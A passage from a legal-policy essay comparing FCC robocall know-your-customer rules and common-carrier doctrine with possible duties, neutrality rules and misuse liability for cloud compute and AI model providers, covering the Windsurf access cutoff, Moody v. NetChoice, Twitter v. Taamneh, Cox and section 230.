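Neither proposal had become a final rule by early December 2026. Reply comments on the customer proposal were due on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded know your customer rulemaking proceeding* (2026). That month the FCC also proposed to stop companies it had removed from the database from rejoining it. The FCC has finished rules on access to telephone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet-calling companies will need new national-security certifications before they can obtain American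 numbers directly. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reports that the FCC barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access in the same vote.

### Why the first company in the chain?

The FCC places the main duty on the originating provider because, it argues, the best way to stop an illegal call is to keep it from entering the network. Only the originating provider deals with the caller before the call is made. It can ask for documents, notice that an address is fake and refuse to open the account. If it opens the account anyway, investigators can use its records to look for the caller.

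A company in the middle has much less information than the originating provider. It receives lawful and unlawful calls mixed together from another company, and may not know where they began. The FCC considered making every later company block traffic from an originating provider that neglects its checks, but it had to ask whether all of them could identify that provider. The originating provider is close to Curl and Rozenshtein's least-cost avoider, since it can get the relevant facts by asking its own customer.

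The originating provider earns money from the customer it is supposed to vet. Robocallers buy calls in high volume, so a company that wants their business has a reason not to look closely. The per-call fine is meant to offset that incentive, but it will not deter a company that expects to close before anyone collects. The duties on companies further along the chain therefore matter, because a dishonest originating provider can ignore its own obligations but cannot reach many telephones if other companies refuse its calls.

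Resellers also weaken the argument, because a company that obtains numbers may pass them to a second company, which passes them to a third. By then, it may be that no company that filed paperwork with the FCC knows who the caller is. In a separate proposal published in May, the FCC (2026) linked number resellers to some of the most extensive illegal robocalling schemes. The FCC has also declined, for now, to let an originating provider rely on another company's identity checks, because that could create a loophole.

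### Everyone who buys a phone

The customer proposal drew strong opposition because its basic requirements could apply to everyone with a telephone. CDT and EPIC's *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a filing by two privacy organisations, argues that individuals who make few calls are unlikely to be the source of robocalls, while overseas fraud groups can probably produce false documents. If so, the rule would mostly burden people who have nothing to do with robocalls.

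Some of those people could not comply. CDT and EPIC cite research finding that over 7 million voting-age citizens have no current government photo ID. Someone buying a first telephone has no second number to give. The FCC also asked whether to reject post-office boxes and mail-forwarding addresses because fraudsters use them. People fleeing domestic violence also use them, and some states give survivors substitute addresses so that their abusers cannot find them.

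The problem is sharpest for prepaid service, because low-income customers depend on it and buyers can often get it without proving who they are. Gioino (2026) reports in *A new FCC proposal could spell the end of the burner phone* that privacy advocates worry the harm would extend well beyond people who buy prepaid phones. The EFF, a digital-rights group that filed joint comments with the American Civil Liberties Union, wants the FCC to abandon the plan. It expects the plan to end anonymous telephone lines without reducing spam calls.

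Collecting these records also creates a risk of breaches. CDT and EPIC point to a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people, and to a 2024 breach of call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers. T-Mobile and AT&T are large companies with security departments, but the proposal would also cover over 4,000 small wired carriers and nearly 500 small wireless ones, each of which would hold identity numbers for years after a customer left.

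The FCC expects the additional cost to be minimal because many companies already check customers. That is plausible for business lines but less so for prepaid cards sold in shops. The FCC was still asking what information companies collect from those buyers, so it could not have known how much of the checking would be new.

The FCC has one good reason not to exempt prepaid service completely. Fraudsters can load many prepaid cards into a device called a SIM box and send messages through all of them, so no single card has to look like a high-volume account. But a check on bulk purchases would address this without requiring identification from someone who buys one phone. CDT and EPIC would accept a much narrower rule, and the evidence favours one. Lingo's settlement, the FCC's own example of better checks, concerned business customers and requires documents that businesses normally have.

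### Complaints, call volumes and mistakes

It is hard to say how much the existing rules have achieved. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, as caller-ID authentication and the database took effect. The timing is encouraging, but several rules began at about the same time, some fraud moved to text messages, and people may have stopped bothering to complain. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still put illegal calls at billions a month in November 2026, and the FCC receives more complaints about them than about anything else.

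Complaints are even less useful for finding lawful calls that companies block by mistake. A pharmacy may not find out that its reminder call was blocked, and the patient can't report a call they didn't receive. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) reports that in September the FCC's staff proposed a public scorecard of how well each company protects customers from illegal robocalls. Such a scorecard would reward companies for blocking too much unless it also counted wrongly blocked calls.

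The FCC gives wrongly blocked callers a remedy. Under section 64.1200, a terminating provider that blocks calls must publish a contact point for complaints on its website and handle good-faith complaints for free. If a caller makes a credible claim and the provider agrees that it should not have blocked the calls, it must promptly stop blocking them. A provider that blocks calls based on software analysis must also signal the block to the caller's system, so that the caller knows to contest it. No provider may block a call to 911.

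This is faster and cheaper than the lawsuit a gambling subscriber needed, but the company that made the mistake also decides the complaint, and only callers who already have service can use the process. The April proposal includes a question about how to keep burdens on consumers low, but no appeal for people an originating provider turns away. As with paid information lines, refusal is safer for the company, because it could owe $2,500 for every call if it accepts the wrong customer and the proposal contains no penalty for wrongly refusing service.

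### Who originates a request to an AI model?

None of these rules requires a telephone company to listen to conversations. The companies look mainly at who the customer is, whether the displayed number is genuine and how the account is used. The April proposal comes closest to examining content by suggesting that companies ask high-volume customers what their calls are for, such as marketing or political campaigns. When the message itself matters, as with Belthrough's impersonation calls, people who received the calls can describe it.

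Calling patterns work as evidence because robocallers have to make a great many calls to find the very few people who fall for any one recording. Misuse of AI need not involve such volume. The thief in the hospital example might use a security-testing product for one afternoon, from an account that resembles any other tester's, and the hospital would never see the prompts. A firm that relied only on account patterns could easily miss the theft. Identity checks transfer better to AI, but a verified name does not prove that the customer has permission to test the server.

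The closest counterpart to the originating provider is the firm that deals directly with the user. For the testing product, that is the deployer. When somebody uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both deployer and model provider, so the duty would fall on it either way. If the thief rents processors and runs an open-weight model on them, the compute provider may be the only firm with a customer to check. This is the main reason to consider such checks on cloud services.

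A model provider that serves the testing firm through an API is more like the next telephone company in the chain. As a chokepoint, it could ask what checks the testing firm makes and stop serving a firm that makes none, without having to identify every user of the product. Unlike a telephone company, which only passes a call along, a model provider processes the prompt and generates the answer, so it may be able to recognise an attack that the deployer missed. The case for leaving detection to the deployer is therefore weaker than the case for leaving it to the first telephone company.

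## Are cloud and model providers common carriers?

Cloud and model providers are probably not common carriers under current American law. A cloud company that rents out processors fits the traditional definition better than a model provider does, but federal communications law doesn't classify either as a common carrier. A legislature could still give them a carrier's duties, and two researchers have drafted a bill that would impose some of those duties on model providers. How much such a law would interfere with misuse controls depends mostly on its exceptions.

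### The two-part test

American courts usually take their definition of a common carrier from two 1976 decisions of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lawyers call both cases NARUC, after the association of state utility regulators that brought them against the FCC.

*National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1976) concerned the FCC's plan to license companies that would sell dispatch radio, the kind taxi firms use, without regulating them as carriers. Judge Wilkey wrote that a common carrier "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently". It can still offer a specialised service that few people need, and it can turn customers away on traditional grounds, such as a lack of room. But a company that makes "individualized decisions" about whether to deal with each customer, and on what terms, is not a common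 carrier. Wilkey expected the radio companies to sign long contracts and pick new customers who would fit in with the existing ones, so he agreed with the FCC that they were not common carriers. He left room for a new challenge if the companies later behaved differently, because a company's status depends on what it does, whatever the regulator calls it.

In the second case, the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), Wilkey added that customers must "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". He also held that a company can be a common carrier for one activity and not for another. Courts had not treated cable television companies as carriers, but FCC rules required them to lease some channels on a first-come, nondiscriminatory basis. Wilkey found that most two-way messages on those channels would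 be common carriage, even though the rules also required the companies to prohibit gambling and obscenity there. An AI company that bans all its customers from writing malware could therefore still meet the definition.

### Processors, hosted models and model APIs

Raw compute best fits the definition of a common carrier service. Cloud companies sell small amounts of capacity at posted prices to almost anyone with a payment card, so they appear to offer it to the public indifferently. Large orders are different because the parties negotiate them and the best chips are scarce. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a partner that develops models. Since common carrier status can vary by activity,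 the same cloud company might be a common carrier when it rents one processor to a student and a private contractor when it supplies a whole data centre to a model developer.

Cloud customers also choose the programs and data they run, so the content is their own. It is harder to show that a cloud company "transmits" that content, because its processors change the data they receive. A judge might decide that the company is processing data rather than carrying it.

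A company that hosts an open-weight model runs a model someone else trained. It can offer this service as openly as raw compute, and the customer chooses the model and writes the prompt. But the output also depends on training by a developer who may never deal with the customer, such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi model is available in GitHub Copilot. A customer who has fine-tuned the model on its own data and written detailed instructions can more plausibly claim to have designed the output than one who just types a question.

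A proprietary API is the worst fit for common-carrier status. The provider has trained the model and decided what it should refuse, and the model writes the answer. A customer's lawyer could cite Wilkey's discussion of the simple signals that cable subscribers would send back along the line. He thought a signal could be the customer's own even if the customer decided only whether to send it, and he accepted any two-way use in which the customer "explicitly or implicitly" determined the return message. A prompt does loosely determine what a model writes about. But nobody else helped determine the cable subscriber's signal, whereas a person who asks a model for a working exploit usually needs the model to design it.

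It is also unclear whether model providers offer their services indifferently. They commonly reserve the right to refuse or drop a customer, but under the NARUC test what they do matters more than their terms of service. OpenAI's identity checks for risky security work could fit an indifferent offer if everyone who meets published conditions gets access, but not if staff make individualized decisions about applicants.

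This test gives providers an incentive to be selective, because a company can stay outside the definition by selecting its customers. The test is therefore least likely to impose a duty to serve on the companies that turn the most people away. A court can use it to decide whether a company already behaves like a carrier, but not whether it should.

### Why broadband is no longer common carriage

Even an AI company that passed the NARUC test would not come under the FCC's carrier rules, because Congress added narrower definitions to the Communications Act in 1996. The long dispute over broadband was about how to apply those definitions.

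Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow lawful internet traffic because of its content or a commercial deal. The FCC classified broadband as a common-carrier service in 2015 so that it could impose net neutrality rules, then reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024, each time under a different president. Courts upheld the first two orders because they then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the Act meant and struck down the 2024 order.

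The Act treats a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service", which means transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers capabilities such as generating, storing, processing or retrieving information. Judge Griffin held that broadband is an information service because it lets subscribers retrieve what other companies have stored on their computers. The FCC objected that a telephone call would then be an information service too, since callers get information from each other. Griffin answered that a telephone company merely transmits what a speaker creates.

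Cloud and model providers have an even weaker claim to common-carrier status than broadband companies. The FCC's own 2024 order listed cloud computing and machine learning among the capabilities of information services, and Griffin noted that everyone agreed with that classification. These businesses would not have been common carriers even if the FCC had won.

The judges ruled only on what Congress had already authorised. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* adds that state net neutrality laws remain in effect. Imposing similar duties on AI companies would likewise take a new statute from Congress or a state.

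### Windsurf and the case for a new law

Such a statute could be justified even if AI companies don't carry anything. Sitaraman points out that public utility law has also covered grain elevators, slaughterhouses and property insurance. These businesses typically provide a service that many other activities need, and something limits competition between them, such as high switching costs or a market that a few firms can serve most efficiently. Much of this law protects businesses from other businesses, such as a supplier that favours one of two similar customers. Many other activities clearly need cloud capacity and AI models, so the argument is mainly about whether something limits competition between the providers.

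Ramzanali and Rajan rely on estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023. Sceptics see such changes as evidence that competition limits each provider's power. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that customers may face a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for the few months it is ahead.

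Their main example is Windsurf, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude. In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3.x models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf was willing to pay for the capacity but could not get enough from other suppliers. Users could still reach Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini at a discount. Some users switched to competing products.

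Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the reported sale was the main reason and said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited limited computing capacity, which Anthropic wanted to keep for lasting partners. Ramzanali and Rajan suspect a further motive, since Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business. By January 2026, Windsurf's default model was based on Claude.

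None of Anthropic's stated reasons involved misuse. The episode is good evidence that a model provider will drop a customer for competitive reasons, and that a customer given only a few days' notice can lose business. It is weaker evidence of monopoly power, because Windsurf could immediately offer its users a rival model and the product survived.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, expect more such conflicts as model companies buy businesses that use their models. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules. He and Ramzanali note that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans some large platforms from favouring their own products, but that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

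The bill in *AI Neutrality* would prohibit a model provider from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed or reliability. Ramzanali and Rajan took this wording from the section of the Communications Act that governs telephone companies. The provider's own products would count as customers. The provider could not favour its affiliates when computing capacity was short, and it could never use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because antitrust lawsuits would have to proceed one company at a time and companies have little incentive to make voluntary promises.

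They write that this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but under the draft, Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main rival is not similarly situated to other customers. The rule on scarce capacity would apply if Anthropic had moved Windsurf's share to Claude Code, but perhaps not if Anthropic had given it to an ordinary customer.

### Equal treatment or every lawful use?

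The bill is narrower than a carrier's duty to serve. A model provider that refuses all requests to probe a server, including requests from its own products, treats all requesters equally, but the hospital's security tester still gets no help. A duty to serve every lawful use would require the provider to help the tester.

The case for that broader duty rests on how much other businesses depend on a few models. If most products run on three companies' models, those companies' usage policies work much like laws, even though no legislature has passed them. A duty to serve would leave lawmakers to decide what is forbidden. It would also give a provider a legal ground to refuse when an official privately urges it to drop a lawful customer. Mountain Bell, the telephone company that an Arizona prosecutor threatened over recorded sex lines, had no such ground and cut its customer off.

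The main difficulty is safety, because a model provider often can't tell the hospital's tester from a thief, and if it answers the thief, it has supplied the exploit. If the law penalises wrong refusals, providers will answer more doubtful requests, whoever later pays for the harm. Some dangerous requests are also legal, because legislatures are slow to deal with new risks. This objection is weaker for cloud companies, because they don't write anything for their customers. But they too might have to keep serving a suspicious customer until they had evidence of a crime.

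Opponents can also argue that competition already protects customers. Providers set different limits, so customers can try another company if one refuses them, and a stricter company can attract businesses that want a cautious model. A duty to accept every lawful use would remove that choice. But the argument works only while the limits differ. If all the leading providers refuse the same security testing, the tester's only alternative may be an open-weight model.

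Any such duty could also burden small companies. Ramzanali and Rajan's bill sets no minimum company size or market share, and its definition of a foundation model covers almost any AI component that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, so it could apply to a small company selling a spam filter as well as to Anthropic. It would probably also cover a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, although a customer refused by one host can often take the same model to another. Since the case for these duties depends on market power, the bill should cover only companies above a set threshold of market power.

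### When forced service becomes forced speech

The First Amendment also limits what a legislature can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the services the laws might cover. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that forcing a company to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the company is engaged in its own expression and the forced access would alter that expression.

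In the earlier cases Kagan drew on, a state could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply or make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. But a state could make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, and Congress could make law schools admit military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools expressed anything by admitting them. Facebook's main feed is closer to the newspaper, since Facebook selects and ranks posts under its own content standards. Kagan suggested that Facebook's direct messages might be different.

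By this reasoning, a duty to rent out processors should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. A cloud company expresses no more by renting out a processor than the law schools did by providing interview rooms. A company that hosts an open-weight model is in a similar position unless it filters the model's answers by its own standards.

A law requiring Anthropic to sell Windsurf access to Claude would not change what Claude writes, but a law requiring it to answer every lawful prompt would. Anthropic could argue that deciding what its model will write is as expressive as editing a newspaper, and *Moody* does not settle whether that is right. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett considered the related case of platforms that let an AI model decide which posts are "hateful", and doubted whether a human being had then made a choice that the Constitution protects.

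McBrien (2024) thinks the Supreme Court majority in the NetChoice cases signalled protection mainly for platforms that enforce their own content guidelines. If courts take the same view of AI, a model provider with a published usage policy will be in a better position than one that refuses requests without a stated standard. The legal director of Public Knowledge, which supports net neutrality, was relieved that the ruling had not undermined common-carrier and nondiscrimination laws in general (Communications Daily, 2024). Justice Thomas wanted the lower courts to keep considering the common-carrier doctrine when they heard the cases again.

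The government's purpose also matters. Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions on social media, and Kagan rejected that aim. She contrasted the Texas law with a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court upheld that rule in 1997 because its purpose was to keep the stations in business, not to change what viewers heard. A neutrality law that protects businesses like Windsurf from a competitor is closer to the cable rule. A law meant to correct political bias in AI models would have the same weakness as the Texas law.

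### The missing exception for misuse

Ramzanali and Rajan accept that providers must be able to refuse some customers, such as terrorists and criminal groups. They promise exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their draft bill does not provide them.

Clause (d) lists three things after the words "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to". The first two make sense, since a provider should not have to give access to companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain government lists, or to obstruct compliance with the law. The third, clause (d)(3), is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" or to deal with security incidents. Read literally, this means only that the bill does not oblige providers to protect anyone against misuse. It does not permit them to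 refuse service for that purpose. Since nothing else in the bill would impose such an obligation, clause (d)(3) has no useful effect.

This must be a drafting slip, and Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text as a blueprint rather than a finished bill. A court might reach the result they wanted anyway, because the main rule prohibits only unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and refusing a suspected thief may well be reasonable. But the provider has to decide before it can be sure, and without a clear exception it would be taking a legal risk. The customer's lawyer could also argue that the bill names the customers a provider may refuse, and that a suspected hacker is not one of them unless the government has put the hacker on a list.

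Changing "require" to "prohibit" would only partly solve the problem, because a provider could then describe almost any refusal as protection against malicious activity. Under the new wording, Anthropic could have presented the Windsurf decision as a security measure, although The Decoder speculated that the company might also have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI.

The FCC's net neutrality rules dealt with a similar problem more carefully. Under the 2015 rules, whose approach the FCC revived in 2024, broadband companies could block or slow lawful traffic only as "reasonable network management". The company needed a primarily technical reason, not some other business reason, and had to tailor the practice to a legitimate purpose, taking into account how its network worked. It could therefore slow traffic to relieve congestion, but could not use congestion as a pretext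 for slowing a rival's video service. A separate provision left companies free to make "reasonable efforts" to address unlawful activity.

In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast had secretly interfered with file-sharing, and rejected its defence that it was managing its network. A court set the order aside two years later because the FCC had lacked the authority to issue it, not because it found the practice reasonable.

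An AI law could not simply copy the requirement of a technical reason, because deciding whether a customer is planning a break-in is a judgement about people. But it could keep the rest of the structure. A workable exception might read:

> Nothing in this section prohibits a provider from refusing, limiting or ending access as a reasonable measure against unlawful activity or a serious risk to safety or security. A measure is reasonable only if the provider adopts it mainly for that purpose, tailors it to the risk and to what the provider can observe, and applies it equally to its own products, its affiliates and its competitors.

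"Serious risk" covers requests that are dangerous but lawful. Like the reference to network technology in the FCC's definition, the phrase about what the provider can observe makes the standard depend on the provider's technical capabilities. A model provider that can see and block a single request for an exploit would struggle to justify closing a testing company's whole account because of one bad user. A cloud company may be unable to block a single request, so it would need stronger evidence against the testing company itself before cutting it off.

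Under the condition of equal treatment, Anthropic could require every company that sells security testing through its models to check that users control the systems they test. It could not impose that check on Windsurf while exempting Claude Code, or drop Windsurf merely because OpenAI was about to buy it.

The bill would already make providers publish their policies on denying service, which would help customers spot unequal treatment. The exception should state that providers need not publish the details of their detection methods, since thieves could use them to avoid being caught. Congress would also have to choose who enforces the law. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, possibly alongside lawsuits by state attorneys general and private parties.

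## Who pays when a customer misuses the service?

If a thief uses a security-testing product to steal a hospital's patient records, the thief is liable for the damage. But the hospital may never identify the thief, or the thief may live abroad or have no money. The hospital will then consider suing the deployer that sold the product, the model provider behind it or the compute provider that rented out the processors. A telephone company could usually defeat this kind of claim because it did not choose what its customers said.

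### A bishop and a boy scout

In 1969 Donald Jackson, who had a weekly radio programme in Buffalo, New York, urged listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused a local bishop of fathering children by women and girls in his church. The telephone company leased Jackson the equipment that played it. The bishop complained, and a company manager who had listened to the recording said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson added new accusations.

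In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974), a bishop sued the telephone company for defamation over messages from a subscriber, Jackson, and lost in the New York Court of Appeals. Judge Gabrielli wrote separately that only Jackson had published the messages. He reasoned that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel a customer typed on a leased typewriter, even if IBM knew about it. He thought the telephone company had even less control than IBM, because it had to supply its equipment for any legal use and its terms did not let it cut off a subscriber for defamation.

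Telegraph companies had a weaker defence than telephone companies because their clerks handled every message. *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co* (Mirmira, 2000) explains that courts could therefore treat a telegraph company as a publisher, although a privilege protected it unless it acted with malice. So even between two kinds of common carrier, liability depended on how much the company did to the message. A compute provider does about as much as the telephone company did, while a model provider does far more than a telegraph clerk.

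In 1999 the same court extended the telephone rule to email. An impostor had opened accounts with Prodigy, an early internet company, in the name of Alex Lunney, a fifteen-year-old Boy Scout, and emailed a scoutmaster a death threat. Prodigy was free to refuse customers, but the court still compared it to a telephone company and held that it had not published the email. Lunney also argued that Prodigy should have checked who was opening the accounts. The court rejected this argument because Prodigy would have had to investigate millions of applicants.

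That part of the decision is less convincing today. A Prodigy employee had conceded that the company was the only online service that did not ask new customers for a credit card, and the FCC now expects telephone companies to make the kind of check the court found too burdensome. Mirmira objects that the ruling left Lunney with nobody to sue, because Prodigy could not identify the impostor. At a minimum, Mirmira would require internet companies to keep accurate customer records and release them when a court orders them to.

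### Knowledge is not enough

The US Supreme Court has since decided two major cases about companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law. The first arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that makes anyone who aids and abets international terrorism liable to its victims. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their services, and had done too little about it.

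In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an ISIS attack. To aid and abet, a company must consciously and culpably take part in a particular wrong and help it succeed. These companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and their recommendation algorithms matched posts to readers regardless of content. The family mainly objected that the companies had failed to act, but it identified no duty requiring a communications company to drop customers who used its service for illicit purposes.

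The ruling leaves some room for other claims. A court needs less evidence of guilty intent when a company's help is more direct, and more when it is less direct. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)* suggests that a platform would risk liability only if it made some extraordinary or custom arrangement with a group like ISIS. A model provider would run that risk if it specially trained a model for a customer it knew to be a criminal, but probably not if it sold the same customer ordinary API access.

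The second case concerned music piracy. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used for illegal copying. It sent warnings, then suspended accounts, and could terminate service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy it was notified about. A jury ordered it to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

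On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Thomas wrote that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show either that the company induced infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get free music, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve known infringers was not enough to prove intent.

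Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* notes that the *Cox* majority seems to have discarded a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In its version of that standard, the Ninth Circuit held online services liable if they knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*. That version would have suited claims against model providers well, because they can often take such measures. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright.

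Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no reason to limit liability to two routes. She would also have allowed aiding-and-abetting claims. Someone who gives a person a gun, knowing for certain that the person will shoot someone, can be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Cox did not have that knowledge, because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a whole household or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers.

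Sotomayor's reasoning distinguishes more sharply between the AI layers than Thomas's does. A cloud company that rents processors to the testing firm resembles Cox selling a connection to a smaller internet company, because it cannot tell which of the firm's users is the thief. A model provider that stores prompts may have a record of one account asking for an exploit against one hospital, which in her view could help prove intent.

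### Why the hospital would plead negligence

*Cox* and *Taamneh* were both about secondary liability, meaning a company's responsibility for someone else's wrong. In a negligence claim, the hospital would argue that the company itself was careless, so it would not have to prove that the company wanted the break-in to happen. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the loss. In *Cox*, Thomas relied on copyright precedents and was reluctant to extend liability beyond what Congress had written into the Copyright Act. Negligence is mostly judge-made state law, and state courts decide how far it reaches.

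These claims are still hard to win. American courts often find that a business has no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or has itself increased the danger. The hospital would have to argue that selling an automated attack tool without checking permission increases the danger. Its losses would also be mostly financial, such as the cost of notifying patients and rebuilding systems, and negligence law usually doesn't let strangers recover purely financial losses. If a patient died because the break-in had disabled a ventilator, the family would have a much stronger claim.

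Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should let people recover for financial and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes a "malfunction" rule, under which a claimant could reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness if a model did something like an intentional crime. This rule fits cases where a model goes wrong by itself better than cases where it follows a thief's instructions.

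### Protection in exchange for acting on notices

Congress and the European Union have given some intermediaries conditional safe harbours. Under the American one for copyright, enacted in 1998, a website that stores its users' uploads avoids liability for infringing ones if, among other things, it removes them when a copyright owner sends a proper notice. If the uploader objects, the site must restore the material unless the owner goes to court. To be protected, companies must also adopt, and reasonably carry out, a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. Cox had lost its protection because it had no reasonable policy.

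The safe-harbour scheme is optional, so it influences companies only if they fear liability without it. Sotomayor complained that the majority had made it obsolete for internet providers, and Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that it would no longer do anything. Thomas answered that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no liability. That is a correct reading of the text, but Sotomayor is right that the ruling removes providers' incentive to comply with the scheme. A legislature that wants AI companies to meet conditions for a safe harbour must first make sure they would face some liability without one.

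The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, not only copyright infringement. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access company, is not liable for what it transmits if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. This protection does not depend on what the company knows. A hosting company, which stores information its customers provide, loses protection if it knows of illegal content and does not act quickly. In a damages claim, it can also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

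The Act also bars EU countries from imposing a general duty on either kind of company to monitor what it carries or stores, or to look for illegal activity. A company that investigates voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection just for doing so. Courts and authorities can still order a company to stop a specific infringement.

Notices from victims work poorly against AI misuse. A copyright owner can find a pirated song because it stays online, but when a thief uses an AI service against a hospital, the prompt passes through in seconds and the hospital never sees it. Any notice the hospital sent would probably be about the thief's account rather than particular content. The company would then have to decide whether that customer was likely to offend again, which is harder than deciding whether to remove a song.

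Model providers also fit neither European category. They generate new text, so they do more than transmit information unchanged or store what a customer supplied. A cloud company has a better claim to hosting protection, at least when it stores customers' data and programs. Renting out processors for a calculation less clearly counts as storage.

### When the company writes the text

Section 230, passed in 1996, is the broadest American safe harbour. Congress wrote it in response to another case about Prodigy, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held the company to a publisher's strict standard for an anonymous message accusing a securities firm of fraud. The court's main reason was that Prodigy screened its bulletin boards, so the company was worse off for having tried to moderate them. The statute bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or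 speaker of information that someone else provided, and separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Courts have held that section 230 protects a company even after it receives a complaint. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the home telephone number of a man named Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats. America Online removed the first post, but similar ones kept appearing, and a federal appeals court held in 1997 that he could not sue the company over them. Mirmira argues that Congress meant to encourage companies to police their services and instead removed every legal reason to do so. That is fair for ordinary defamation and negligence claims over users' posts, but it goes a little far overall, because section 230 does not protect companies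 from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

The protection covers only information from "another" provider, and a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information does not qualify. A model composes its answer, so it is hard to say the user provided it. A federal court in California accepted this argument in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. The claimants had lost money to an investment scam advertised on Meta's platforms, and said the scammers had made the ads with Meta's generative AI tools. The judge held that if the tools wrote fraudulent sentences that the scammers had only loosely inspired, the sentences were Meta's own.

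This could matter a lot, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, because a company that contributed to someone else's false advertising is liable only if it knew about or intended the fraud, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal law without knowledge or intent. They also set out the argument in Meta's favor, that the tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what they type. That argument is convincing if a user asks a model to correct the spelling of a scam letter, but much less so if the user asks for a working exploit, which the model has to design.

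A deployer that only passes on what Claude or ChatGPT wrote can argue that the information came from another company, an argument the model provider can't make. But a deployer that gives the model detailed instructions has probably helped to create the answer. The argument also doesn't cover a product that breaks into a server, because breaking into a server isn't publishing.

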